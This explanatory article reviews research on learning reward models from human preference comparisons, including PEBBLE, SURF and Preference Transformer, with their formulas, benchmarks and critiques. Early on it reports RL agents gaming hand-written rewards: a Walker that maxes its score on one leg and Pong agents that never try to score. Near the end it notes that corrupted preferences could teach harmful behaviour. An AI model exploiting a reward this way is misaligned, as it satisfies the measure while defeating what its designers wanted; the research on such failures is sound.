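# Jinwoo Shin's work with Kimin Lee and Pieter Abbeel on learning rewards from fewer human preferences

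## Learning a reward from comparisons, 2017 to 2021

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and it gradually adjusts its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions) to collect more reward. Usually an engineer writes the formula for the reward by hand. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher instead looks at two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to give scores that agree with the teacher's answers. Developers of language models use the same approach, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Comparing clips takes up the teacher's time, and Jinwoo Shin, Kimin Lee and Pieter Abbeel have worked on reducing that time, most directly in two papers,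 SURF (2022) and Preference Transformer (2023).

Shin is a professor at KAIST, a university in South Korea. According to KAIST's *Jinwoo Shin* page, he received a doctorate in mathematics from MIT in 2010 and turned to machine learning after joining KAIST in 2013. Lee was his doctoral student. According to KAIST's *Members* page, Lee finished his PhD in 2020, went to the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral fellow hosted by Abbeel, then moved to Google Research, and later returned to KAIST as an assistant professor. Abbeel directs Berkeley's Robot Learning Lab and wrote his own thesis on robots that learn from demonstrations. Shin and Lee had worked together on reinforcement learning, though not on preferences, before they worked with Abbeel. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) passed the images an agent sees through a randomly re-initialised network layer,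 so that colours and textures kept changing and the policy had to rely on more robust features. (Honglak Lee, a co-author of that paper, also co-wrote SURF and Preference Transformer.) By 2021 Shin, Lee and Abbeel had co-written a paper on how agents explore, a subject that is important to the work described below.

### A walker on one leg

A hand-written reward goes wrong when it measures something slightly different from what its designer wanted. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found a clear example in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks. The suite supplies a reward for making a two-legged figure, the Walker, walk. An agent trained on that reward reached the maximum score while using only one leg. The researchers then trained a Walker without that reward by answering 200 queries, each a request to say which of two clips was better, and it walked on both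 legs.

An engineer could patch the formula, but only after noticing the one-legged gait, and would then have to notice whatever the agent finds next. For a backflip, it isn't even clear what the first formula should be. Demonstrations are the other common approach, but a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's is hard to steer through the movement. Someone who can't write the formula or perform the flip can still tell a good flip from a bad one.

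### From a comparison to a score

Most of the work discussed here runs the same loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program picks two segments from the recording. A segment is a short clip, stored as a sequence of states (the agent's situation at each moment) and actions.
2. The teacher says which segment is better, or that they are equally good, and the program stores the answer as a label. If the teacher cannot compare them, the program throws the pair away.
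3. The reward model trains on all the labels so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the reward model's scores. The new policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

Step 3 needs some rule connecting scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the score that the reward model gives to the state and action at time $t$. The model's probability that the teacher prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$ is

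$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

So one adds up the scores in each clip, and the bigger the gap between the two sums, the more confident the prediction. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the stored labels:

$$L = -\big[\, y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \,\big]$$

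The label $y$ has $y(1)=1$ and $y(0)=0$ if the teacher chose $\sigma^1$, $y(1)=0$ and $y(0)=1$ if the teacher chose $\sigma^0$, and $y(1)=y(0)=1/2$ for a tie.

Suppose the scores in $\sigma^1$ add up to 2 and those in $\sigma^0$ to 1. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 0.73. If the teacher does prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$, and training widens the gap between the sums a little. If the teacher prefers the other clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$, and training pushes the sums harder in the opposite direction. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities and losses. As with chess ratings, comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

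### The 2017 starting point

People had learned rewards from comparisons before, on small problems with hand-coded features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint effort of OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did it with deep networks on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors read a sentence or two about each task and then compared clips one to two seconds long, averaging three to five seconds per query. With 700 labels per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari was harder. The human-taught runs used 5,500 queries per game, and the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. A one-legged robot, the Hopper, learned to do backflips from 900 queries in under an hour. The teachers judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

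Christiano and colleagues also found that people have to keep providing comparisons throughout training. When they collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task, and the policy then maximised that part. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

Christiano and colleagues also accounted for human error, a problem that comes up again in 2021. The Bradley-Terry formula gives almost no probability to a mistake on an easy comparison. If one clip's total predicted reward is 10 higher and the teacher picks the other by mistake, the loss is about 10, compared with almost zero for a correct answer, so one wrong label can outweigh many correct ones. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random. This keeps every predicted probability at or above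 5%, which caps the loss from any single label at about 3.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. It concluded that reducing the amount of feedback further was already bringing diminishing returns. This reasoning holds for non-expert labour and tasks where a few thousand answers are enough, and it is still a fair challenge to later work on reducing feedback.

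### PEBBLE

PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues developed at Berkeley without Shin, keeps the reward model and the loss from 2017 and changes nearly everything else. The researchers considered the 2017 system wasteful because its policy learned by an *on-policy* algorithm, which updates the policy only from what the current policy has just done and then discards the data. Such algorithms need a great deal of experience, and the teacher has to keep answering while the agent slowly gathers it.

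The first change comes before the teacher says anything. A new agent moves at random, and two clips of a robot twitching on the floor give a teacher very little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore starts with a phase of pure exploration, 10,000 steps in the experiments, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among all the states visited so far. If even the $k$-th nearest is far away, the agent has got somewhere new. Maximising this quantity spreads the agent's visits over more of the space (formally, it raises an estimate of the entropy of the visited states). By the first query, the teacher has varied and fairly coherent movement to compare. The 2021 exploration paper that Shin, Lee and Abbeel wrote together is among the works Lee and colleagues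 cite for this idea.

The second change is in how PEBBLE chooses which pairs to show. It draws a large batch of candidate pairs and keeps those where the predicted preference is closest to fifty-fifty, since an answer the model can already predict adds little. The 2017 method similarly trained several reward models and picked the pairs they disagreed about. Both methods beat picking pairs at random on the four-legged Quadruped, but neither helped on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. Christiano and colleagues had also found tasks where choosing pairs by disagreement hurt performance.

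PEBBLE uses Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an *off-policy* algorithm, which stores all past experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Each stored step carries the reward it was given at the time, so the rewards in the buffer become inconsistent as the reward model changes. To fix this, PEBBLE relabels the entire buffer with the new reward model after each change. This takes some computation but no human effort, and it lets each new answer from the teacher revise the value of all the agent's past experience. In a test on the Quadruped with 1,400 queries, relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further.

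As a baseline, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 method around a newer on-policy algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and named the result Preference PPO. They ran both methods on three locomotion tasks, ten times each, with budgets of 400, 700 or 1,400 queries for PEBBLE and 1,400 or 2,100 for Preference PPO. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE reached the level of SAC trained on the true reward, while Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. Comparing each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward is the right approach because SAC needs less experience than PPO regardless of where the reward comes from, and a direct comparison would have mixed the two effects. Adding the exploration phase to Preference PPO improved it on two of the three tasks.

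The robot-arm tasks are weaker evidence that PEBBLE can learn from few human answers. On six tasks from the Meta-world benchmark, it again matched SAC with the true reward, but it was allowed 2,500 to 10,000 queries on the four easier tasks and up to 50,000 on the other two. The 2017 contractors took three to five seconds per answer. At that rate, a person would need about 40 to 70 hours to answer 50,000 queries, but in these experiments a program gave the answers.

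In a few small tests, the researchers taught PEBBLE themselves. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries, the Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200, and the Hopper to do a backflip with 50, never spending more than an hour. The 2017 backflip took 900 queries, and some of that reduction is probably real. But both backflips were shown only on video, with no score to compare, and a teacher who designed the algorithm and knows exactly which movement to reward is about as good as teachers get.

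In 2022, SURF built on PEBBLE and learned more from the same number of queries by also training on behaviour that no teacher had judged.

### Teachers made of code

A program called a scripted teacher answered most of PEBBLE's queries. It summed the benchmark's own reward over each of the two segments and chose the segment with the larger sum, and the agent received only that choice, not the reward.

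Researchers test methods for learning without a reward on tasks that already have one because the known reward lets them measure exactly how well the agent did. They can also repeat the experiment enough times to get reliable statistics. PEBBLE's locomotion results alone covered three tasks and three limits on the number of answers, with ten runs of each combination. That makes 75,000 answers if every run uses all the answers it is allowed. A person would need at least 60 hours to give that many, not counting any variations on the experiment.

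The price is that the scripted teacher is unnaturally good. It never slips, and it judges by the very quantity on which the researchers will later grade the agent. Christiano and colleagues ran both kinds of teacher and could put a rough size on the difference: on the robotics tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient, and on most Atari games they often did about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. One task went the other way. The contractors teaching a four-legged robot, the Ant, had instructions to prefer clips where it stood upright, and this guided learning better than the benchmark's own reward. So a scripted query count is usually an optimistic guess at the human one. (In 2023 the work on Preference Transformer looked directly at how often human and scripted teachers disagree.)

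Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tried to make the scripts less perfect. B-Pref is a benchmark of two locomotion and two robot-arm tasks with six scripted teachers, each of which departs from perfection in at most one way:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
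| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, then flips 10% of the labels |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both segments are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

PEBBLE beat Preference PPO in most settings, even though this time both had the exploration phase and chose queries by disagreement. This suggests that much of PEBBLE's advantage comes from off-policy learning with relabelling. Both methods performed well with the Skip and Equal teachers. On the Quadruped, these teachers were even more useful than Oracle, so forcing a choice between near-identical clips seems to waste a question.

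Both methods often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which sometimes give wrong answers. The Mistake result fits the arithmetic above, where one flipped label on an easy pair produces an enormous loss. The Stoc result is harder to explain, because the reward model's assumption about this teacher is correct. When two clips have reward sums of 2 and 1, Stoc picks the worse one 27% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Most likely, a few hundred or a few thousand noisy labels are too few to average out the noise. If so, the methods that use the fewest queries are the most vulnerable to wrong answers. Lee and colleagues tried one standard remedy, label smoothing, which trains the model on targets of 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%. It made only a marginal difference on the Walker with 500 queries and the Mistake teacher.

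## SURF and the use of unlabelled behaviour, 2022

PEBBLE's reward model learns only from clips that a teacher has compared, which make up a small part of the agent's behaviour. In a Walker run with 100 queries, the teacher compares at most 200 clips of 50 steps each, or 10,000 of the agent's 500,000 steps. Computer vision researchers had eased a similar shortage of labels by letting a partly trained classifier label new images and by training it on altered copies of images that people had labelled. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adapted both techniques to reward learning. SURF changes only how the reward model trains, so researchers can add it to any method that learns a reward from comparisons. Park and colleagues added it to PEBBLE.

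### Labels from the reward model itself

After each round of answers, the program draws extra pairs of clips at random from the agent's stored experience. It draws 100 extra pairs for every pair the teacher has judged if the total budget is below 1,000 queries, or ten otherwise. A run with 100 queries therefore has about 10,000 unjudged pairs. These require no human effort, because the agent has already produced the behaviour.

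When one of these pairs comes up in training, the reward model predicts the teacher's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula. Whichever clip gets a probability above one half becomes the winner, and this verdict is the pair's pseudo-label. It counts only if the winner's probability, the model's *confidence*, is above a threshold $\tau$. The combined loss is

$$L^{\text{SSL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L(\sigma^0_l, \sigma^1_l, y) + \lambda \, L(\sigma^0_u, \sigma^1_u, \hat y)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big(P[\sigma_u^{k^*} \succ \sigma_u^{1-k^*}] > \tau\big) \Big]$$

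$L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for one pair. The subscript $l$ marks a pair the teacher has judged and $u$ an unjudged pair, $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label, and $k^*$ is the clip it marks as preferred. The term $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the confidence passes the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so a doubtful pair doesn't contribute to the loss. Park and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 1 and put four unjudged pairs into each training batch for every judged one, because many unjudged pairs fail the threshold. They used $\tau = 0.99$ for most tasks and $0.999$ for Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah.

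A small average difference in predicted reward per step is enough to meet a confidence threshold of 0.99. The reward model's confidence reaches $\tau$ when the gap between the two clips' summed scores is $\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$, which is about 4.6 for a threshold of 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. SURF's clips are 60 steps long, so a gap of 4.6 takes an average difference of only 0.08 per step. The model's output lies between -1 and 1, so this is about 4% of the largest possible difference. SURF does not check whether predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

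A label changes the gap between two clips with a force equal to one minus the probability that the model already gives to that label. When the model is confident and wrong, a pseudo-label that has just passed the threshold therefore pushes the gap in the wrong direction with a force of only 0.01. But it does so every time the pair comes up, and thousands of similar pairs may be pushing the same way. A teacher's answer that contradicts the model pushes back with a force of 0.99, about a hundred times as hard. The model also recomputes its pseudo-labels at every training step, so one such answer can reverse many of them.

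Like the 2017 method, SURF picks its queries by disagreement, here among three reward models, so it is unlikely to query a pair that all three get wrong. Park and colleagues knew that wrong pseudo-labels could do harm, and cited the B-Pref results on noisy teachers as their reason for using a confidence threshold. The threshold removes pairs the model is unsure about, but it doesn't remove pairs the model has labelled confidently and wrongly.

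### Cropping the clips

SURF's other technique, temporal cropping, makes more training examples out of each label. The program picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps, cuts a stretch of that length from each of the two 60-step clips in a pair, and keeps the original label. The stretches may start at different points, but they must be equally long because the reward model compares summed rewards, and a longer stretch would have more terms. With these settings, one labelled pair can yield 1,441 different cropped pairs, though most overlap heavily.

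Cropping relies on a teacher giving the same answer when up to a quarter of each clip is removed. That is nearly always a safe assumption for a walking robot, which repeats the same stride. It is less safe for a robot arm that spends most of a clip reaching for a window and slides it open in the last few steps.

The program also crops the unjudged pairs after the model has pseudo-labelled the full clips. If the model is 99% confident about the full clips but only 80% confident about a cropped version, training brings the two predictions closer together. This is *consistency regularisation*, which trains a model to give similar outputs for slightly altered versions of the same input.

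### Experiments with scripted teachers

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-world and three locomotion tasks (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped) from the DeepMind Control Suite, running each task five times. All the preferences came from a script that made no mistakes, rather than from people. With the same number of queries, SURF outperformed PEBBLE on all six arm tasks, and on four of them it matched SAC trained on the true reward. It also improved on PEBBLE in locomotion, with budgets of 100 or 1,000 queries.

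The clearest result came from Window Open, in which the arm has to slide a window open. With 400 queries, SURF matched SAC, while PEBBLE with the same number was far behind. This is sound evidence that SURF helps on this task. Park and colleagues add that PEBBLE needs 2,500 queries to do as well, about six times as many, but that factor is a rough guess. They took the 2,500 from the 2021 PEBBLE paper, where Lee and colleagues used a different rule to choose which pairs to show the teacher. It was also the budget Lee and colleagues had allowed, and a smaller one might have worked. A better estimate would come from giving PEBBLE more queries in SURF's own set-up until it caught up.

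Even in that comparison, SURF's reward model could train for longer than PEBBLE's. The commands in the published code, alinlab's *SURF*, include a setting called "reward_update", which limits how many rounds of training the reward model gets after each batch of answers. The limit on Walker is 1,000 for SURF and 50 for PEBBLE, and on Hammer, where the arm drives in a nail, it is 20 and 10. SURF needs more rounds because it has far more pairs to get through, and a thousand rounds on a handful of labels might well have made PEBBLE worse. Still, some of SURF's advantage could come from longer training, and running PEBBLE with the same limit would have shown whether it does.

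The savings also vary widely between tasks. Hammer still took 10,000 queries, or 8 to 14 hours of a person's time at the 2017 contractors' pace, compared with about half an hour for Window Open. Park and colleagues say the locomotion queries take a few minutes of human time. That is fair for 100 queries, but 1,000 would take about an hour.

To test each technique's contribution, they added pseudo-labels and cropping to PEBBLE separately on Walker with 100 queries. Each improved the result, and the two together did best. The same pattern held on Window Open and Hammer. When they varied the number of queries on Walker between 50 and 400, SURF outperformed PEBBLE throughout, by the widest margin at 50 and 100. This makes sense because unlabelled behaviour should help most when labels are scarcest, although a reward model trained on 50 labels is also the most likely to mislabel that behaviour.

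Cropping did better than two simpler ways of altering a clip. Multiplying the robot's state by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 helped somewhat, and adding random noise to the state made things worse. Neither added anything when combined with cropping. Thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 all worked on Walker, and only 0.95 hurt. The weight $\lambda$ on the pseudo-labels mattered more. In practice, it is hard to tune $\lambda$ or choose between 0.99 and 0.999 for a new task, because someone who uses preferences for lack of a reward has no score for comparing settings.

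In the last experiments, the agent received only images of 84 by 84 pixels instead of exact joint positions and speeds. SURF again improved on PEBBLE, and on Walker it needed 200 queries to come close to an image-based agent trained on the true reward. Park and colleagues relied less on pseudo-labels here, using one unjudged pair for every judged one instead of four, and on Walker and Quadruped they cut the weight on pseudo-labels to a tenth.

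### The similarity trap

A year later, in *STRAPPER*, Kang, He and colleagues (2023) objected to consistency regularisation. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but they argued that a slight change in behaviour can reverse a teacher's preference. For example, a teacher may prefer a car that drives smoothly to one that drives crookedly, but reverse that preference if the smooth driver fails to avoid a pedestrian at a single moment. The two smooth clips are almost identical, yet they deserve opposite labels. Kang and colleagues call this the *similarity trap*, in which a model trained to treat similar clips alike misses the moment that changes the preference.

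STRAPPER tested PEBBLE with four ways of using unjudged pairs. One was plain pseudo-labelling, as in SURF, and the other three added consistency regularisation by scaling the robot's state up or down by at most half a percent. These three matched or beat plain pseudo-labelling on two locomotion tasks but did poorly on two robot-arm tasks. To fix this, STRAPPER adds a loss term that penalises the model for fitting a pair to the label of another, unrelated pair, which pushes the model's predictions away from fifty-fifty. With this term, STRAPPER matched or beat SURF on the arm tasks, but the term lowered performance in locomotion.

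This is weak evidence for the trap itself. Kang and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported learning curves without a table of scores. Their scripted teacher added up rewards over the clip, so it had no special rule for letting one fatal moment outweigh everything else. The arm tasks may have suffered simply because they demand precision and scaling the state moves the gripper slightly away from the handle. The argument does apply in principle to SURF's cropping, which can cut out the decisive moment and keep the label. Yet STRAPPER uses SURF's cropping, and cropping helped on both arm tasks where Park and colleagues tested it separately. People are more likely than scripted teachers to judge a clip by a single moment, but none of these experiments involved people.

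### Later methods measured against SURF

*Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) trains the agent's value function (its estimate of future reward) on the current reward model, measures how well that value function fits the teacher's answers, and adjusts the reward model accordingly. Unlike SURF, it does not use unjudged pairs. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compared the two methods on three locomotion and three arm tasks, with 100 to 4,000 scripted queries. Averaged over the six tasks, Meta-Reward-Net reached 70% of the performance of SAC with the true reward, PEBBLE 53% and SURF 43%. The paper's own method, also called STAR, reached 94%.

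So here SURF did worse than the method it was built to improve. It's hard to square this with the 2022 results. Bai and colleagues gave Window Open only 100 queries, a quarter of what Park and colleagues had used, and a reward model with so few labels may produce many wrong pseudo-labels. But on Walker, Park and colleagues had found SURF's advantage to be greatest at 50 and 100 queries. Differences in implementation may explain part of it, since researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. (Bai is also a co-author of Meta-Reward-Net.)

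STAR argues that a reward model trained on few labels becomes overconfident about them. When a label says that one clip is simply better, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so no finite gap is large enough. STAR replaces the target of 100% with $1-\varepsilon$, so that the best gap is $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ and training stops widening it there. The same label smoothing had barely helped against wrong answers in B-Pref, but STAR uses it to limit overconfidence. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which was enough for a noticeable gain, the best gap is 4.6, which is exactly the confidence threshold at which SURF starts accepting pseudo-labels. STRAPPER's remedy instead makes predictions more confident. STAR has the better evidence, with five runs per task and separate tests of each component.

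Bai and colleagues also measured how much the agent's value function overestimates the reward the agent will actually receive. On Cheetah, the overestimate was 32% for SURF, 25% for Meta-Reward-Net and 7% for STAR. These percentages fit the diagnosis, but they are hard to take literally because a learned reward has an arbitrary zero point.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented VOTP, the most direct challenge to SURF's pseudo-labels, at ICML in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Like SURF, VOTP labels thousands of unjudged pairs, but the labels come from outside the reward model. A video model pretrained on clips of everyday human activity turns each clip into a list of numbers, placing clips that look alike close together. An algorithm called optimal transport then matches unjudged clips to judged ones at the lowest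 total distance. If clip A mostly matches clips the teacher preferred, and clip B mostly matches clips the teacher rejected, VOTP labels A as better. VOTP discards weak matches using a threshold, as SURF does with uncertain labels. The reward model's mistakes can't feed back into the labels, though any bias in the video model can affect them.

Luu and colleagues gave each method only ten judged pairs. They worked *offline*, meaning the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never tries anything new. The table compares their results with those of Bai and colleagues.

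| Test | Unit | Teacher's labels only | SURF | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, locomotion | % of SAC with true reward | 70 (PEBBLE) | 55 | 88 (STAR) |
| Bai and colleagues, robot arm | % of SAC with true reward | 36 (PEBBLE) | 31 | 100 (STAR) |
| Luu and colleagues, locomotion | normalised score | 65.3 | 59.5 | 92.8 (VOTP) |
| Luu and colleagues, robot arm | % success | 31.0 | 51.0 | 67.6 (VOTP) |

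On the arm tasks, SURF's pseudo-labels were a large improvement over ten labels alone, doubling the success rate on Door Open from 37% to 74%. On the Hopper, they made results worse. On one of its two datasets SURF scored 9.3, compared with 36.5 for the same learner without pseudo-labels and 91.1 for VOTP. Luu and colleagues suspect *confirmation bias*, in which a reward model with too little supervision labels pairs wrongly and then learns from its own errors. Human judgement can't explain both Hopper losses, because only this dataset, of the eight tested, had labels from people. On the other Hopper dataset, where the labels were scripted, SURF's pseudo-labels still lowered the score from 89.1 to 65.5.

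### SURF as a baseline today

Researchers still cite SURF but no longer always include it in their experiments. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared its method with five others, and SURF was not among them. The method shows the teacher pairs of clips in which the robot arm moves clearly and in different directions, so that they are easy to compare. It also rewards the agent for exploring states similar to those the teacher liked. Its best version averaged a 97% success rate on six arm tasks, against 54% for Meta-Reward-Net and 53% for PEBBLE. Those two were far apart in the STAR experiments, which is another reason to be careful with any one ranking.

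*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise doesn't compare its method with SURF. Its agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan ahead. The paper compares this method with Meta-Reward-Net and with RUNE, a 2022 method that Lee and Abbeel co-wrote, which sends the agent towards behaviour on which its reward models disagree. Averaged over training on ten arm tasks, UBP2 succeeded 76% of the time and the other two about 61%. SURF remains a natural comparison for methods that use unjudged pairs, like VOTP, but it is no longer the main method that new work has to outperform.

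Later methods have kept cropping more often than self-labelling. STRAPPER uses it, and so does QPA, a 2023 method that Ni and colleagues compared with their own, which trains on snippets of 35 to 45 steps. VOTP's settings also list a "subsample length" shorter than the full clip, which looks like the same idea. Cropping may have been easier to adopt because it doesn't depend on the reward model being right.

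### Funding and misuse

The acknowledgements in *SURF* list Samsung Electronics, a Korean government programme and "OpenPhilosophy", the last without a grant number. In the paper's ethics statement, Park and colleagues warn that a malicious user could teach an agent harmful behaviour by giving corrupted preferences, and that reducing the effort of teaching makes this easier. They call for attention to safety in real-world use but propose no safeguard. Pseudo-labelling adds to the concern because it would extend 100 malicious answers to 10,000 unjudged pairs, just as it does with honest answers.

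## Preference Transformer and real human judgements, 2023

SURF gave the reward model more training pairs but kept the assumption that a teacher judges a clip by adding up the rewards of its moments. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) replaced that assumption in *Preference Transformer*. They suspected that reward learning needs so many answers because the usual formula poorly describes how people judge. They also answered the queries for their main experiments themselves, whereas a script had answered all of SURF's.

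### What adding up rewards leaves out

Under the usual formula, the reward is Markovian, meaning that a moment's score depends only on the current state and action, and every moment counts equally. Kim and colleagues doubted both assumptions. A teacher watches a clip from start to finish, so an early event can change how a later one looks. People are also very sensitive to striking moments. In an eye-tracking study the paper cites, video game players took longer to react and moved their eyes more in situations that could bring a large reward or penalty.

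Preference Transformer therefore gives each moment an importance weight $w_t$ as well as a reward $\hat r_t$:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^0_t\, \hat r^0_t + \exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the clip up to time $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. If the reward depends only on the current step and every weight is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

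Suppose a robot walks well for two moments and then falls, with rewards of 1, 1 and -1. In another clip it shuffles along, with a reward of 0.2 at each of three moments. The plain sums are 1 and 0.6, so the ordinary formula gives the first clip a 0.60 chance of being preferred. If the three moments are weighted 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the sums become -0.6 and 0.2, and the chance drops to 0.31. A Markovian model could also get this case right by giving the fall a reward of -5. It fails only when the same state and action deserve different scores in different clips.

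### How the network produces rewards and weights

A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, processes a sequence by combining information from different positions in it. The first part of Preference Transformer is a *causal* transformer, meaning that at each position it uses only that position and earlier ones. It takes the 100 states and actions of a clip in order and, for each moment, produces a list of numbers that summarises the clip so far.

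A final attention layer turns each summary into a reward $\hat r_t$ and two vectors, $q_t$ and $k_t$. It compares the $q$ of every moment with the $k$ of every moment, earlier or later, which is why the layer is called *bidirectional*. For a clip of length $H$, the importance weight is

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp\langle q_i, k_t\rangle}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}\exp\langle q_i, k_{t'}\rangle}$$

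The network divides one unit of attention from each moment $i$ among all the moments in the clip, and $w_t$ is the average share that moment $t$ receives. The weights therefore add up to 1, so the network computes a weighted average. With equal weights of one third, the example above would give 0.53 instead of 0.60, though training can compensate by scaling the rewards. The network learns both the weights and the individual rewards from the teacher's choices, using the usual cross-entropy loss, without labels for either.

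Policy training uses the rewards but not the weights. For each recorded moment, the network takes the last 100 steps and outputs a reward, and an ordinary algorithm trains the policy to maximise the total reward. In the example, the agent would therefore choose walking well and falling (total 1) over shuffling along (0.6), even though the model predicts that the teacher would usually choose the shuffle. Kim and colleagues left the use of the weights in policy training to future work.

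The policy also sees only the current state, while its reward depends on the past. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, called this combination theoretically inconsistent. Kim and colleagues had tried giving the policy the previous predicted reward as a form of history, but the scores fell. They attributed the drop to an algorithm whose settings were tuned for Markovian problems.

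### Results with human answers

The main experiments were offline, so the agents learned from existing recordings. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. The locomotion tasks use the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, and in Robosuite a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can. Each of these three groups of tasks has four datasets. For each dataset, Kim and colleagues watched pairs of three-second clips and answered between 100 and 1,000 queries.

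They trained Preference Transformer and two other reward models, a standard Markovian model and an LSTM, on the same answers. The LSTM, an older kind of network, also uses history, but here it counted every moment equally. They then used Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline algorithm, to train a policy on each learned reward, with eight runs per dataset. Robosuite scores are success rates, and the other scores are scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

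| Average over four datasets | True reward | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robosuite | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer scored highest on nine of the twelve datasets. The LSTM scored highest on both Walker2d datasets, and the Markovian model did so on the cube-lifting dataset recorded by operators of mixed skill. Most of Preference Transformer's locomotion lead over the Markovian model comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, which contains the experience of a partly trained agent. Preference Transformer scored 84.5 on it and the Markovian model scored 11.6, a gap that accounts for 18 of the 21 points between their locomotion averages.

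The AntMaze result is much stronger, but it's hard to say which part of the design produced it. Preference Transformer differs from the LSTM in both network type and weights, and Kim and colleagues didn't test a transformer with equal weights. They plotted only two AntMaze clips, in which the weights jump, as one would hope, when the ant turns towards the goal or flips over.

They also judged the AntMaze agents by eye. Across 40 trials they compared anonymised runs, skipping pairs in which both agents failed equally, and preferred Preference Transformer's runs to those of either rival. Hiding the names was sensible, but the judges were the same people who had taught the agents, so the test can't show whether anyone else would agree.

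The clearest case for using history in the reward is a double backflip, because the reward has to depend on how many times the Hopper has already turned. The agent learned the double flip by acting, with PEBBLE's exploration and relabelling, and the researchers answered three rounds of 100 queries. On the project page, Kim and colleagues report that an agent with a Markovian reward, trained on the same number of answers, struggled to land. The evidence is on video, as with the earlier backflips.

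### When people and scripts disagree

When Kim and colleagues repeated the main experiments with a scripted teacher, the ranking in locomotion changed. The LSTM now averaged 85.6, Preference Transformer 80.1 and the Markovian model 79.6. Tests with a script alone would have given little reason to use Preference Transformer for locomotion. On AntMaze it stayed ahead, with 50.0 against 39.0 and 26.3 for the other two. Better modelling of human judgement is a hard way to explain that lead, because the script adds up Markovian rewards, as the Markovian model assumes. Kim and colleagues suggest that history also helps the network produce a more useful reward.

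The researchers compared the human teachers' answers directly with the script's and found high rates of disagreement on all the tasks. In one AntMaze pair, the script chose the ant nearer the goal, although it had flipped over, and the human teacher chose the other one. In a Walker2d pair, the script did not account for a fall.

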